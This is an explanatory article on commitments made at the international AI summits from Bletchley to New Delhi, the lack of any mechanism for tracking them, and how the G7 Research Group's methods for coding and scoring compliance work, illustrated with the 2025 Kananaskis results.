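# Applying G7 and G20 compliance-scoring methods to AI summit commitments

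## What do governments promise at AI summits, and who checks?

The AI summits are international meetings, held about once a year since 2023, at which governments discuss artificial intelligence with one another, with the companies that build it and with researchers. Every summit so far has ended with at least one Declaration, a text that participants endorse but that has no legal force and that no parliament has to ratify. If somebody notices that a government has ignored a Declaration, that government risks some embarrassment.

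The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part) and the larger G20 have issued long lists of similar promises for years, and both academics and the governments themselves have developed ways to check whether members keep them. The AI summits have no settled way of checking.

### The four summits so far

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was mainly about the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), also records that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Among other things, the signatories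 resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

Governments met in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, with South Korea and the United Kingdom as co-chairs. Signatories are easier to miscount for this summit than for the others, because it produced three government texts with two different sets of signatories. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, reprints all three. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, on cooperation between AI safety institutes (public bodies that test AI models and study their risks). On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed a longer text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

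China is on neither list. The UK government's press release closing the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, mentions Chinese representatives from government, companies and universities, but does not point out that China is missing from the list of signatories. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, reported that China had joined the talks but not signed. Brazil and Ireland, which had both agreed to the Bletchley text, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand appear on it.

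France hosted the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. The agenda had widened to include jobs, energy use and access to AI for poorer countries. The list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the final statement has 60 names, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 61 countries and regional blocs. China signed this time, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against "excessive regulation". According to CSIS, the British government had different reasons for not signing.

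India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi Declaration is dated 19 February but was released on the evening of the 21st. Published counts of its endorsers vary from 86 upwards because governments kept joining and because some reports counted only countries while others included international organisations. On 21 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of 86 countries and two international organisations, as the Deccan Chronicle reported in *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Together they make up the 88 in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the following days, bringing the total to 91 in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A copy on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade,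 *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it seems to date from before those two joined.

The fullest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. The best count is therefore 92, or 90 for countries alone. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Comparing the list with earlier counts indicates that Colombia was the last to join.

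The New Delhi Declaration has a longer list of endorsers, but some countries that endorsed earlier statements are missing from it. Nigeria and Türkiye agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse the one from New Delhi. Seven countries on the Paris list, including South Africa and Thailand, are also missing. Only 19 countries and the European Union appear on all four lists, for the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. That count includes New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration late. It excludes the United States and the United Kingdom because they did not endorse the Paris statement, and China because it did not endorse the Seoul one. The G7 has the same members every year, so a researcher can follow each of them from summit to summit. Tracking a fixed group of governments across the AI summits would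 leave out the United States, the United Kingdom and China, the three that people most often ask about.

The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

### What companies signed

Companies have also made promises at these summits, in separate documents, but news coverage often confuses them with government promises. On 21 May 2024, the opening day in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies undertook to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most capable models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations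 had signed by February 2025. One of the original companies, Zhipu AI, is Chinese, although the Chinese government did not sign a Seoul text itself.

The New Delhi summit followed the same pattern. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their AI systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have tended to neglect.

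Companies made these pledges, and governments did not sign them. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders "note" the companies' commitments, which does not oblige any government to act. If a company never publishes its safety framework, it has broken its own promise, but the failure does not count against any country's record.

Even well-informed readers mix up the documents. The Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*, a post from the week after the New Delhi summit, describes the "Delhi Declaration" as emphasizing real-world usage data and multilingual models. The Declaration covers neither subject; both are in the companies' pledge. An auditor who made that mistake would grade 90 governments on promises made by a group of technology firms.

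### Commitment, compliance and effectiveness

Checking a promise involves three separate things. Suppose a landlord writes to a tenant in October, "I will have the boiler serviced by 1 December."

That sentence is a commitment, which in summit diplomacy means a specific statement in which the signatories bind themselves politically to future action. If the landlord had written only that he recognises the importance of warm homes, the tenant could not hold him to anything.

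Compliance means carrying out a promise through action taken after it was made. If a landlord promises to have the boiler serviced and a heating engineer then services it, the landlord has complied. The tenant can confirm this from the engineer's receipt, without measuring the temperature of the home.

Effectiveness is whether the conduct changed the problem the commitment was about, in this case a cold flat. The landlord may comply fully, but the flat may still be cold because heat escapes through the windows. If he forgets the engineer altogether and the flat is warm because the winter is mild, he deserves no credit.

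The same distinction applies to the research network that the Bletchley signatories resolved to support. To check Japan's compliance, one would look for money, staff or institutions that Japan put into such research after November 2023. Whether the research made any AI system safer is a question about effectiveness. That is much harder to answer, because it would require evidence about the systems and some idea of how they would have turned out without the research.

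### Has anyone followed up?

In their summit declarations, governments have not recorded which of them kept their earlier promises. Some later texts do refer to earlier summits, but mostly to praise or acknowledge them. At Seoul, leaders said they were building on "the work laid out" at Bletchley, and ministers acknowledged the "achievements initiated" there without listing them. The closest the ministers came to reporting progress was noting that an independent scientific report on AI safety had appeared in interim form. In Paris, the signatories commended both earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", which probably refers to the companies' pledges. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention any earlier summit.

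One promise from Seoul shows the gap clearly because it had a deadline. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" for consideration before the summit in France. The UK government put this plan at the top of its press release. Nine months later, the Paris statement didn't mention thresholds. Officials may have done the work elsewhere, but nobody could tell from the Declarations. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both been part of the plan, did not sign the Paris statement.

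Two other passages look like the beginnings of a follow-up procedure. In the Statement of Intent, the ten countries and the European Union said they intended to "report progress" on AI safety science, but no later Declaration contains such a report. The Paris signatories named four upcoming events at which to "follow up on our commitments", including a summit in Kigali and the United Nations AI for Good conference, but did not specify who would report what to whom.

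*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) faults the New Delhi Declaration for setting up no mechanism to track its voluntary commitments, and the summit series for having no accountability framework that carries over from one summit to the next. It argues that without monitoring, the promises risk becoming "performative". The paper was written for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors. Its main complaint is that civil society groups are invited to speak but have little say over agendas and outcomes, and an organisation that campaigns for more influence has an interest in finding fault with the present arrangement. However, anyone can check what it says about tracking by reading the Declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues,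 2026) comes from policy research and takes a compatible view. It says the series still runs on informal structures, agendas that each host sets for itself and an ad hoc secretariat. Under that arrangement, it is hard to see who would be responsible for tracking past promises.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded in 2016, has more than 150 partners from industry, academia, civil society and the media. In *Building Momentum*, it volunteered to track progress on past and future summit commitments. It also undertook to state clearly what participants had agreed at each of the four summits and "exactly where we stand on implementation", which would be close to a full audit.

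The result so far is much narrower. On 6 July 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects, an online Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report called "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress". The Hub "will begin to track" actions arising from international summits, and it will open to the public in spring 2027, a few months at most before the Geneva summit. It relies on what organisations report about their own actions and progress. The first named contributors were a commercial production studio at the BBC and a programme at the think tank New America, neither of which signed any Declaration. The annual report is supposed to provide an independent assessment based on these submissions, and it may well do so for the organisations that take part. However, a government that has done nothing about its promises has little reason to submit an entry. The July announcement contains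 no findings about any government and does not explain how the Partnership would handle missing submissions.

Governments and outside groups already check other international promises in three ways. In collective stocktaking, the parties to an agreement review their combined progress towards a shared goal, as the parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change do every five years. In self-reporting, governments assess how well they have kept their own past promises and publish the result, as the G7 does in its accountability reports. In outside scoring, people independent of the governments select commitments and grade each member on each one. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has worked this way since 1996. Its sister, the G20 Research Group, used this method to grade an AI commitment from the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, held three years before the AI summit in the same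 city.

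## What counts as a commitment under the G7 Research Group's rules?

In June 2025 the G7 leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, and published statements running to about 6,100 words. Kirton, Kulik and Warren (2025), writing for the G7 Research Group, counted 148 commitments in them. Such a count requires deciding which sentences are promises, and where one promise ends and the next begins. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out the rules for these decisions. The program, at the University of Toronto, wrote the manual for the G7 Research Group and its sister groups, which follow the G20 and the BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and some newer members).

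### Where the rules came from

The economists von Furstenberg and Daniels devised the original method in *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* (1992). They identified 209 undertakings specific enough to measure in the economic declarations of the first 15 summits, from 1975 to 1989. For each one, they divided the change a country achieved by the change it had promised. If a government promised to raise growth from 3% to 5% and reached 4%, it scored 0.5. The average score was 0.317, so governments delivered roughly a third of what they had promised.

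That arithmetic works only if the promise contains something to measure, and many summit promises do not. For the 1986 Tokyo summit, von Furstenberg and Daniels found four undertakings they could score. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) lists 39 commitments for the same summit. The counts differ partly because von Furstenberg and Daniels read only the economic declarations, but they were also much stricter about what they could score.

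Ella Kokotsis and John Kirton extended the method to the environment, debt and aid to Russia. They examined how the United States and Canada had treated 83 commitments made between 1988 and 1995 (Kokotsis and Daniels 1999, *G8 Summits and Compliance*). They allowed only three scores (−1, 0 and +1), which let coders grade promises that had no number in them. Kokotsis also wrote a formal definition of a commitment, and *G7/8 Summit Commitments, 1975–2006* (Kirton, Kokotsis and Malleson 2003) applied it to the documents that leaders had issued since the first summit. Under that definition, a commitment could lack a deadline, a target or a stated method, as long as it was specific enough in some respect for a coder to measure.

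### The five tests

The current definition has five tests, and a passage has to pass all of them.

A commitment must be discrete, meaning it has its own action or goal and a coder can separate it from the commitments around it. At Kananaskis, the leaders were determined to "enhance border management and enforcement" and to "dismantle" the crime groups that profit from smuggling people. Those are two commitments, although both depend on the same "we are determined to". In a 2016 text, by contrast, leaders promised to tackle all sources of terrorist financing, "including extortion, taxation, smuggling of natural resources" and several others. Tackling extortion is not a separate commitment, because the leaders only listed targets without specifying what action they would take.

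A commitment must also be precise enough to check. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic, 2000) gives two examples from an earlier version of the rules. A pledge to "promote global prosperity" fails because nobody can readily measure it, while a pledge to "promote market liberalization" passes because a researcher can look up whether a country has cut its tariffs and quotas. In the 2026 manual, "peace", "prosperity" and "well-being" are usually too general on their own, but "growth" is acceptable because people conventionally measure it by gross domestic product. Coders do not apply this test very strictly. In one of the commitments that the G7 Research Group chose to score from Kananaskis, the leaders only "reiterate" their commitment to "peace and stability in the Middle East", which presumably passed because it mentions a region.

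A statement is politically binding if the leaders have restricted their own freedom to act. "We will support implementation of the work of" an institution meets this test, but "We support the principles of" the same institution does not, because a government can support principles without doing anything. A promise to continue an existing policy also meets the test, on the reasoning that it limits a government's ability to change course.

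To pass the test of future orientation, a statement must be about what members will do, not what they have done or think important. In Juricevic's example, a statement that "reaffirms a commitment to strengthen the credibility of the multilateral trading ..." passes, but one that merely recognises the importance of strengthening it fails. Reaffirmations count because the Global Governance Program assumes that old commitments would lapse, or that governments would take them less seriously, if leaders stopped repeating them. Statements in the present tense can also pass. "We are working towards the completion" of a review by 2019 counted in 2017 because the date was still in the future.

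The last test, called "we-ness", requires members to bind themselves or an institution they control. "We strongly encourage closer cooperation between the IMF and World Bank" passes because G7 governments have a dominant say in both institutions. "We encourage the developing countries" to take on more trade obligations fails, although the verb is the same, because it asks others to act. The result can also depend on who is speaking. Coders count a statement by G7 leaders that NATO should do something as a commitment, but they would not count the same words from BRICS leaders, whose countries are not NATO members. For statements about what the United Nations should do, the manual's only guidance is the word "variable".

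Coders may combine closely linked consecutive sentences if no single sentence passes every test. The manual's example of a commitment formed this way comes from a 2014 G7 statement on Ukraine. The leaders underscored that the door to a diplomatic solution remained open, and urged Russia "to join us in committing to this path". Neither "underscore" nor "urge" normally makes a commitment, and only the words "join us" suggest a promise by the G7, so a stricter coder could reasonably exclude the passage.

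### Which verbs count

In practice a coder usually begins with the verb. The manual has three lists, and these are the main entries:

| Treatment | Verbs and phrases |
|---|---|
| Commitment | commit, agree, pledge, promise, endorse, seek, will, intend to, are determined to, continue to, reaffirm commitment |
| Sometimes a commitment | support, promote, encourage, stand ready to, should |
| No commitment | welcome, note, recognize the importance, emphasize, urge, look forward to, express confidence in, condemn |

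"Call on" belongs with the verbs that do not count, unless the members control whoever they are calling on.

Most of the difficult cases are in the middle row. Supporting an institution's work, efforts or reforms counts, but supporting its role does not. When a passage uses "should", coders can generally assume a commitment if the passage meets the other tests, "although perhaps not if it is used in the passive tense". The manual's own example, that the G7's capacity to deal with oil shortages "should be improved", is in the passive.

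The lists have also changed. In 2000 Juricevic listed "urge", "call on" and "encourage" as typical words of commitment, and "promote" as a word that did not signal commitment. Coders today would normally exclude "urge" and might well include "promote". The same sentence could therefore count as a commitment in 2000 but not in 2026, or the reverse, which could distort comparisons between the two years' totals.

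### Instruments and outcomes

A commitment contains an instrument, an outcome or both. An instrument is an action that a government controls, such as setting a budget, starting a programme or assigning staff. An outcome is the result the government wants, which also depends on other people and on events. Kokotsis and Daniels made much the same distinction between a "policy measure", such as an agreement to balance the budget, and a "policy outcome", such as lower inflation.

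Coders distinguish instruments from outcomes by asking what the government directly controls. If leaders promise to raise growth in order to create jobs and bring peace, the sentence has the form of a means and an end, but growth, jobs and peace are all outcomes. If G20 members promise more money for the Financial Stability Board (a body that monitors the world's financial system) so that it can carry out reviews, coders treat the whole promise as an instrument because the members control the board. The same action can be an instrument in one text and an outcome in another. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an instrument when leaders offer it as a way to tackle climate change, and an outcome when they promise to take whatever steps are needed to cut emissions.

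A government that promises only an instrument can comply without improving anything. If it promises only an outcome, it can choose its method but may fail to achieve the outcome despite working hard. The Global Governance Program therefore ranks commitments that name both an instrument and an outcome as the most ambitious, followed by those that name only an outcome and then those that name only an instrument.

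Von Furstenberg and Daniels found that governments scored lower on promises of direct policy measures, which they control, than on all other promises, with averages of 0.278 and 0.319. However, only ten of the 209 undertakings were direct policy measures, too few to say much about how the two groups compare.

### Splitting one sentence into several commitments

The manual's main example of splitting is a pledge to "reduce our dependence on imported energy" through conservation and through developing alternative energy sources. The pledge has one outcome and two instruments, and the Global Governance Program counts it as two commitments because a coder can measure each instrument separately.

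Splitting a compound promise into separate commitments makes scoring easier. Suppose a government insulates a million homes but does nothing about alternative energy. With two commitments, the coder can give a good score on one and a bad score on the other, and doesn't have to decide how to score a half-kept promise.

A coder could also use the same manual to justify counting only one commitment. Under a rule shortly before the example, each outcome is a separate commitment, but a series of measures for reaching it "does not usually represent separate commitments". Under the 2000 rules the count was plainly one, because Juricevic told coders in her manual to count a single broad commitment whenever several specific ones served the same goal. The later practice of splitting by instrument seems to have been added without replacing the older rule.

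Some smaller rules limit how coders split statements. They never split a sentence at "or", since a government could comply by doing either thing. They generally split at "and" unless the two halves are very similar, which is probably why "border management and enforcement" remained one commitment. They may split a statement only once, so if leaders list three instruments and three outcomes, coders count three commitments, each with all three outcomes, rather than nine.

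These choices greatly affect the totals. For the first summit, at Rambouillet in 1975, Kirton and Kokotsis once counted 37 commitments. The G8 Research Group's *G8 commitments to 2012* has 14, and Kirton's 2026 table has 15. On 18 June 2026, the day after the G7 summit in Évian, France, Kirton reported 182 commitments, but his full assessment of 29 July has 172. Between an early count by the G7 Research Group and the July assessment, the number of commitments rose from 13 to 18 in the document on cancer and fell from 22 to 19 in the one on geopolitics.

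Kirton notes that Évian's 172 commitments were well above the average of 154 for earlier summits. Because the counting varies so much, a difference of 18 is weak evidence that the leaders promised more than usual.

### High and low binding verbs

After identifying a commitment, coders can also record how strongly its verb binds the members, as either high or low. The manual contains two inconsistent lists for this, both by Kirton.

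In the list from September 2020, "will", "commit" and "will promote" are high, while "agree", "reaffirm", "stand ready" and "support" are low. In March 2026 Kirton proposed a different criterion, whether members say they will do more than before. Under this criterion, promises to adopt, build, implement, enhance or dismantle something are high. Promises to continue, sustain or support something are low, as are reaffirming an old commitment, developing a roadmap, and weak actions such as considering, monitoring or attending a meeting.

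At Kananaskis the leaders wrote, "We will develop a roadmap to promote standards-based markets for critical minerals." This counts as high under the 2020 list because the verb is "will", but as low under the 2026 list because the leaders promised only a roadmap. The newer criterion is more sensible, since almost any promise can use "will", but it requires coders to judge the action as well as the verb.

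Sentences with several verbs are harder still. The manual lets coders go by the first verb, the strongest verb, the average or the context. For a list of G20 climate commitments, coders marked "We are committed to support" as high because of its first verb. They also marked a commitment with "reaffirm" and "commit" as high, but ignored the first verb as preamble. A Kananaskis commitment on training workers for the quantum industry began with "Support initiatives", followed by "promote workforce development". Kirton counted it as high, so he seems to have gone by the stronger verb.

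Of the 20 Kananaskis commitments that the group scored, Kirton coded 12 as high and eight as low. He treats the coding as a measure of ambition and uses it to calculate an ambition-adjusted score.

### Choosing the twenty

The G7 Research Group does not have the resources to follow every commitment, so it scores a selection called priority commitments. It first decides how many it can score, given the number of volunteers and the information available. Its executive members, student leaders and compliance chairs then rank the candidates with colleagues at partner institutions. They may invite others, such as nongovernmental organisations, to take part. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assesses 20 of the summit's 148 commitments.

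The manual's primary criteria are meant to make the selection representative of the summit. Selectors should consider each commitment's importance and take at least two from each of the summit's priority themes, at least one from each document, and at least one from each traditional G7 subject, such as trade, energy or terrorism. A document that contains a fifth of all the commitments should supply about a fifth of those selected, so splitting a sentence into several commitments can affect what the group scores.

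A selection of 20 commitments can't easily meet all these criteria. The Kananaskis statement on AI contained 47 commitments, 32% of the total. Judging by their wording and numbering, only three of the 20 selected (15%) came from it: those on digital divides, on AI for small businesses and on AI in energy systems. Because the selection had to cover so many documents and subjects, the largest statement was likely to be underrepresented.

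Secondary criteria apply only after the primary ones. Selectors can favour commitments that members could carry out, at least to a measurable degree, within the year, and those for which reliable information is available. They should also prefer commitments whose interpretive guidelines, the written rules for awarding each score, already exist or would be easy to write. These preferences are sensible for a volunteer project with a deadline, but they make the selection less representative, because promises that are vague, slow or carried out in private are less likely to be scored. One of the primary criteria also makes the selection less representative, by favouring commitments with many compliance catalysts, which are features of wording, such as deadlines, that may affect whether governments comply. Any resulting change in the average score would be selection bias.

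The preferences are not absolute, as the inclusion of peace in the Middle East shows. But outsiders cannot easily check how much the preferences affected the selection at Kananaskis, because Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen print the 20 chosen commitments in full but ask readers to contact the group for the complete list, including the 128 it did not score.

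## How is a government's conduct turned into a score?

After the G7 Research Group chooses about twenty commitments, its volunteers have less than a year to judge how well each member has kept each one. The 2025 Kananaskis summit required 160 scores, because there were 20 commitments and eight members (the seven countries and the European Union). The rules for scoring are in the second half of the Global Governance Program's coding manual.

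### Writing the interpretive guideline

The director of compliance studies should write the interpretive guidelines for all the commitments, so that every guideline uses the same language and level of detail. Colleagues then review the drafts. Each guideline contains the text of the commitment, a breakdown of its goals and the means of reaching them, background on earlier promises about the same subject, and a description of the conduct that earns +1, 0 or −1.

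How a commitment is broken down can do much to determine a government's score before anyone looks at what the government did. In 2011 the G8 leaders noted that their development aid had grown from $82.55 billion to $89.25 billion in a year, and said they would "strive to maintain our efforts". The Global Governance Program interprets this as a promise to keep up the rate of growth, so each member has to raise its own aid by another 8.1% to earn +1. A country that held its aid steady would fall short, although most readers would take the statement as a promise not to cut aid.

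If a promise contains no number, the guideline has to describe degrees of effort. In 2010 the G20 leaders agreed to speed up measures on the transparency and supervision of hedge funds, credit rating agencies and some financial contracts, in an internationally consistent and non-discriminatory way. A country gets −1 for no new measures, 0 for a "few" new policies that are not internationally consistent and non-discriminatory, and +1 for new policies that are. The manual's dictionary defines "few" as more than one, so it is unclear how to score a country with exactly one new policy. Analysts have to weigh all of a country's actions together, and a single action rarely decides the score.

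Some general rules help scorers weigh the parts of a promise. Parts joined by "and" usually count equally, and a part with a target or deadline counts for more than a vague one. If a promise names both an instrument and an outcome, whichever comes first counts for more. "We will train more nurses to reduce deaths" would emphasize training, while "we will reduce deaths by training more nurses" would emphasize reducing deaths.

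### Collecting the evidence

The monitoring period runs from the end of one summit to the start of the next, but in practice it closes a few weeks early to leave time for comments and editing. For Kananaskis, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen counted actions from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026. Analysts can use a document published later if it is detailed enough to confirm that the government acted within the period.

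Analysts use only public evidence and should use online sources so that readers can check it. They look first at government press releases and announcements, then at material from international organisations, and then at established news outlets. The Global Governance Program prefers government sources because no third party has filtered the information. The drawback is that ministries seldom report their failure to start a programme.

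An analyst who finds plenty of evidence for a +1 needs to report only about eight actions from across the period, with a footnote saying there were more. For a −1, the analyst has to list every source consulted and any actions the government took against the promise. A government can't use one contribution to satisfy two commitments. If leaders promised both debt relief and development aid, for example, money counts towards each only if the government has allocated it to each.

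The score covers the actions of governments, including those of legislatures and central banks to the extent that the executive controls or influences them. Actions by states and provinces can also count. When companies or citizens voluntarily act on a summit commitment, the Global Governance Program puts their conduct in a separate category.

France, Germany and Italy each receive their own score even on trade, where the European Union has formal authority, because they negotiate the G7's trade commitments themselves and influence what the EU does afterwards. The EU also receives its own score. If most of its G7 member countries have not put an EU directive into national law, the EU has complied only partially, but it can still earn +1 by taking legal action against most of them.

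### From a speech to a law

The manual ranks government conduct from weak to strong. The weakest form is official reaffirmation, in which a leader, minister or official repeats the commitment in a speech or press release. Internal review, such as setting up a task force or assigning staff to study the commitment, ranks above that. Funding, whether new or diverted from another use, ranks higher still, and new or altered programmes, regulations and legislation rank highest.

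Kirton added a more detailed scale in 2020. For action at home, verbal references rank lowest, followed by assigning an official, attending a meeting, allocating money, allocating staff, launching a programme and changing the law. Cabinet changes and enforcement, such as fines or prison sentences, rank higher still. A parallel scale for action abroad starts with sharing information, followed by signing treaties, joining or funding international organisations, giving financial support, opening or closing borders and using military force.

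Suppose a government wants to show that it has kept the Kananaskis promise to "enhance border management and enforcement". A minister repeating the promise in parliament is the weakest kind of evidence. The evidence is stronger if the government puts an official in charge, sets a budget, hires border guards, starts a screening programme or passes a law. Courts sending smugglers to prison under the new law would be the strongest evidence.

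Only attendance at later summits has a fixed conversion from this scale to the three scores. A leader who attends in person earns +1, one who sends a deputy earns 0, and one who sends a lower official or nobody earns −1. In all other cases, the score depends on what the leaders promised. A speech could reasonably count for a lot under the Kananaskis promise to "raise awareness" of transnational repression (governments threatening or harming their critics abroad), but it should count for very little under a promise to spend money.

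### The rules for hard cases

If an analyst searches everywhere and finds nothing, the government scores −1, the same as one that acted against its promise. The Global Governance Program acknowledges that incomplete information is likely to lower a member's scores, so governments that publish little are at a disadvantage. However, under the report template at the back of the same manual, analysts leave members with no data out of the average. If seven members have earned +1 and analysts find nothing about the eighth, the average is 88% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

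A government can also get credit for action it took before the summit. If leaders pledge to ratify a treaty and one country ratified it years ago, that country gets +1 as long as it does not withdraw during the monitoring period, because it could have reversed its decision and chose not to. It gets this credit only if there was nothing more it could have done. Money from a budget announced shortly before the summit can also count, but the analyst has to find evidence that the government spent much of it within the monitoring period, or explain why that is very likely.

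The rules on causation are less consistent. Compliance requires "conscious new or altered effort" after the summit, but the same passage says that strict causality is not necessary and that a government might comply "by chance". In practice, analysts do not have to prove that the summit led a government to act, although evidence of a link gives an action more weight. A landlord who promises to have a boiler serviced has still complied if he does it only because his insurer insists. A government can also score well by promising things it was already planning to do. A high score is therefore evidence that governments did what the text describes, but not that the summit changed their behaviour.

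Analysts have given 0 to countries whose constitutions prevent them from complying. The manual's example is Canada's score on commitments about the details of financial regulation. This fits poorly with the reason for counting action by provinces, that a federal government shouldn't make a promise without their support. By that reasoning, Canada should get −1 if it makes such a promise and the provinces do nothing.

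Coders do not adjust a government's score if a recession or a war makes a promise harder to keep, because the government knew when it made the promise that circumstances could change. The Global Governance Program accepts that breaking a promise may sometimes be wise, for instance when new evidence emerges about how to solve the problem, but the government still loses points.

### Promises that run for several years

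Many promises have deadlines several years away, so coders must work out how much a government should have done within one monitoring period. The manual contains two conflicting rules for this.

In the chapter on commitments, coders divide a multi-year target equally by year. If leaders promise in 2020 to raise $100 billion for climate finance by 2025, together they have to raise $20 billion in each of the five years. A government that does nothing until the final year therefore cannot score +1 in the earlier years.

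The chapter on scoring rejects "a simple linear model" for financial promises that run for several years. Its example is a promise to double development aid over six years. Equal steps would add a sixth of the original budget every year, or about 17% of it. The Global Governance Program prefers a constant rate of growth, because many governments plan their budgets in percentage increases. Doubling in six years takes growth of about 12.2% a year, since 1.122 multiplied by itself six times is roughly 2. (The manual rounds this up to 12.5%, after inflation.)

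For an aid budget that starts at $1 billion, equal steps require $1.17 billion in the first year, and constant growth requires $1.12 billion. A government that spends $1.13 billion would be on track under the constant-growth rule but behind under the equal-steps rule. The rules could be compatible if coders used equal division for a total sum that governments have to raise, and constant growth for an annual budget that they have to increase. That would be sensible, but neither rule is limited in this way. The scoring chapter also adds a looser test of whether the government has made progress and can still reach the goal. Irregular payments, or a single large increase at the start, can pass that test too.

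Coders must also decide how much of a joint financial promise each member owes, and the manual is again inconsistent. The chapter on commitments divides the money in proportion to the size of each economy. The scoring chapter says not to do this unless the commitment requires it, and treats government revenue as a better measure of what a country can afford. On its figures for 2007, the United States had 45.6% of the G8 countries' combined economic output but only 26.2% of their combined government revenue. Its share of a joint $20 billion would be about $9.1 billion based on output and $5.2 billion based on revenue.

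For promises that are not about money, both chapters divide the target equally among the years to the deadline. For example, in 2000 the G8 leaders promised to work towards reducing the number of young people infected with HIV by 25% by 2010, so the target for each year is 2.5 percentage points. A member that is on or ahead of schedule earns +1. If it is behind, it earns 0 for taking new action and −1 for taking none.

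Leaders do not always set a firm deadline. In 2009 the G20 promised to phase out fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term", which coders took to mean five or six years. They could therefore accept progress of less than a sixth a year until 2014. After that, a country needed to have finished the phase-out, or be about to finish it, to earn +1.

### Averages and percentages

Each commitment's score is the average across members, each member's score is the average across commitments, and the summit's score is the average of all the individual scores. The G7 Research Group converts these averages to percentages by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100, so −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

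For example, the roadmap on critical minerals (metals and other materials that industries such as battery-making depend on) received the lowest score from Kananaskis. Canada, Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each received 0, and France, Germany and Japan each received −1. The total is −3, which gives an average of −0.375 across the eight members. Adding 1 gives 0.625, and half of that is 0.3125, or 31%.

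None of the members fully kept the promise, so 31% is not the share that did. One +1, three zeros and four −1s would also have produced 31%.

The result is surprising because the G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) appeared on 31 October 2025, well within the monitoring period. The score is probably low because the commitment covered more than the roadmap. The leaders also promised to work with industry, Indigenous Peoples, unions and several other groups, to set minimum criteria for standards-based markets, and to evaluate the effects on the market. In addition, analysts have to score each member separately, and a joint document is weak evidence of what France or Japan did individually. Even so, a reader who saw only the 31% would probably assume that the G7 had never produced the roadmap.

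The conversion also treats every 0 as half of full compliance, or 50%. Kirton and Rapson warn in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* that a member with a 0 could have done much more than half of what it promised. A government can also get a 0 because it has launched a programme but not finished it, or because it faces a constitutional obstacle.

### Feedback, publication and the Kananaskis results

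Since 2002 the G7 Research Group has published two reports on each summit. The interim report covers the months until 1 January, when the G7 presidency passes to the next country, and the final report comes out just before the next summit. Between the two, anyone can send in evidence the analysts missed. The group may revise a score if new material appears, even after the final report. It keeps all feedback anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether a correction came from a government, a campaign group or an academic.

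*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers actions up to 28 December 2025 and gives an average score of 75%. By the final report in June 2026, the average had risen to +0.61, or 80%. The roadmap's score rose from 25% to 31% because Italy's score went from −1 to 0, but the United States' score for supporting peace in the Middle East fell from +1 in the interim report to −1 in the final one.

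In the final report, the European Union came first with 95%, followed by Canada with 93% and the United Kingdom with 90%. Germany and Italy had 78%, France and the United States 73%, and Japan 65%.

Of the 160 individual scores, 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and nine were −1, so members complied fully in about two-thirds of cases. The overall score is higher, at 80%, because each 0 counts as half.

Kananaskis scored lower than the four summits before it:

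| Summit | Interim score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Cornwall 2021 | +0.70 (85%) | +0.81 (90%) |
| Elmau 2022 | +0.70 (85%) | +0.81 (90%) |
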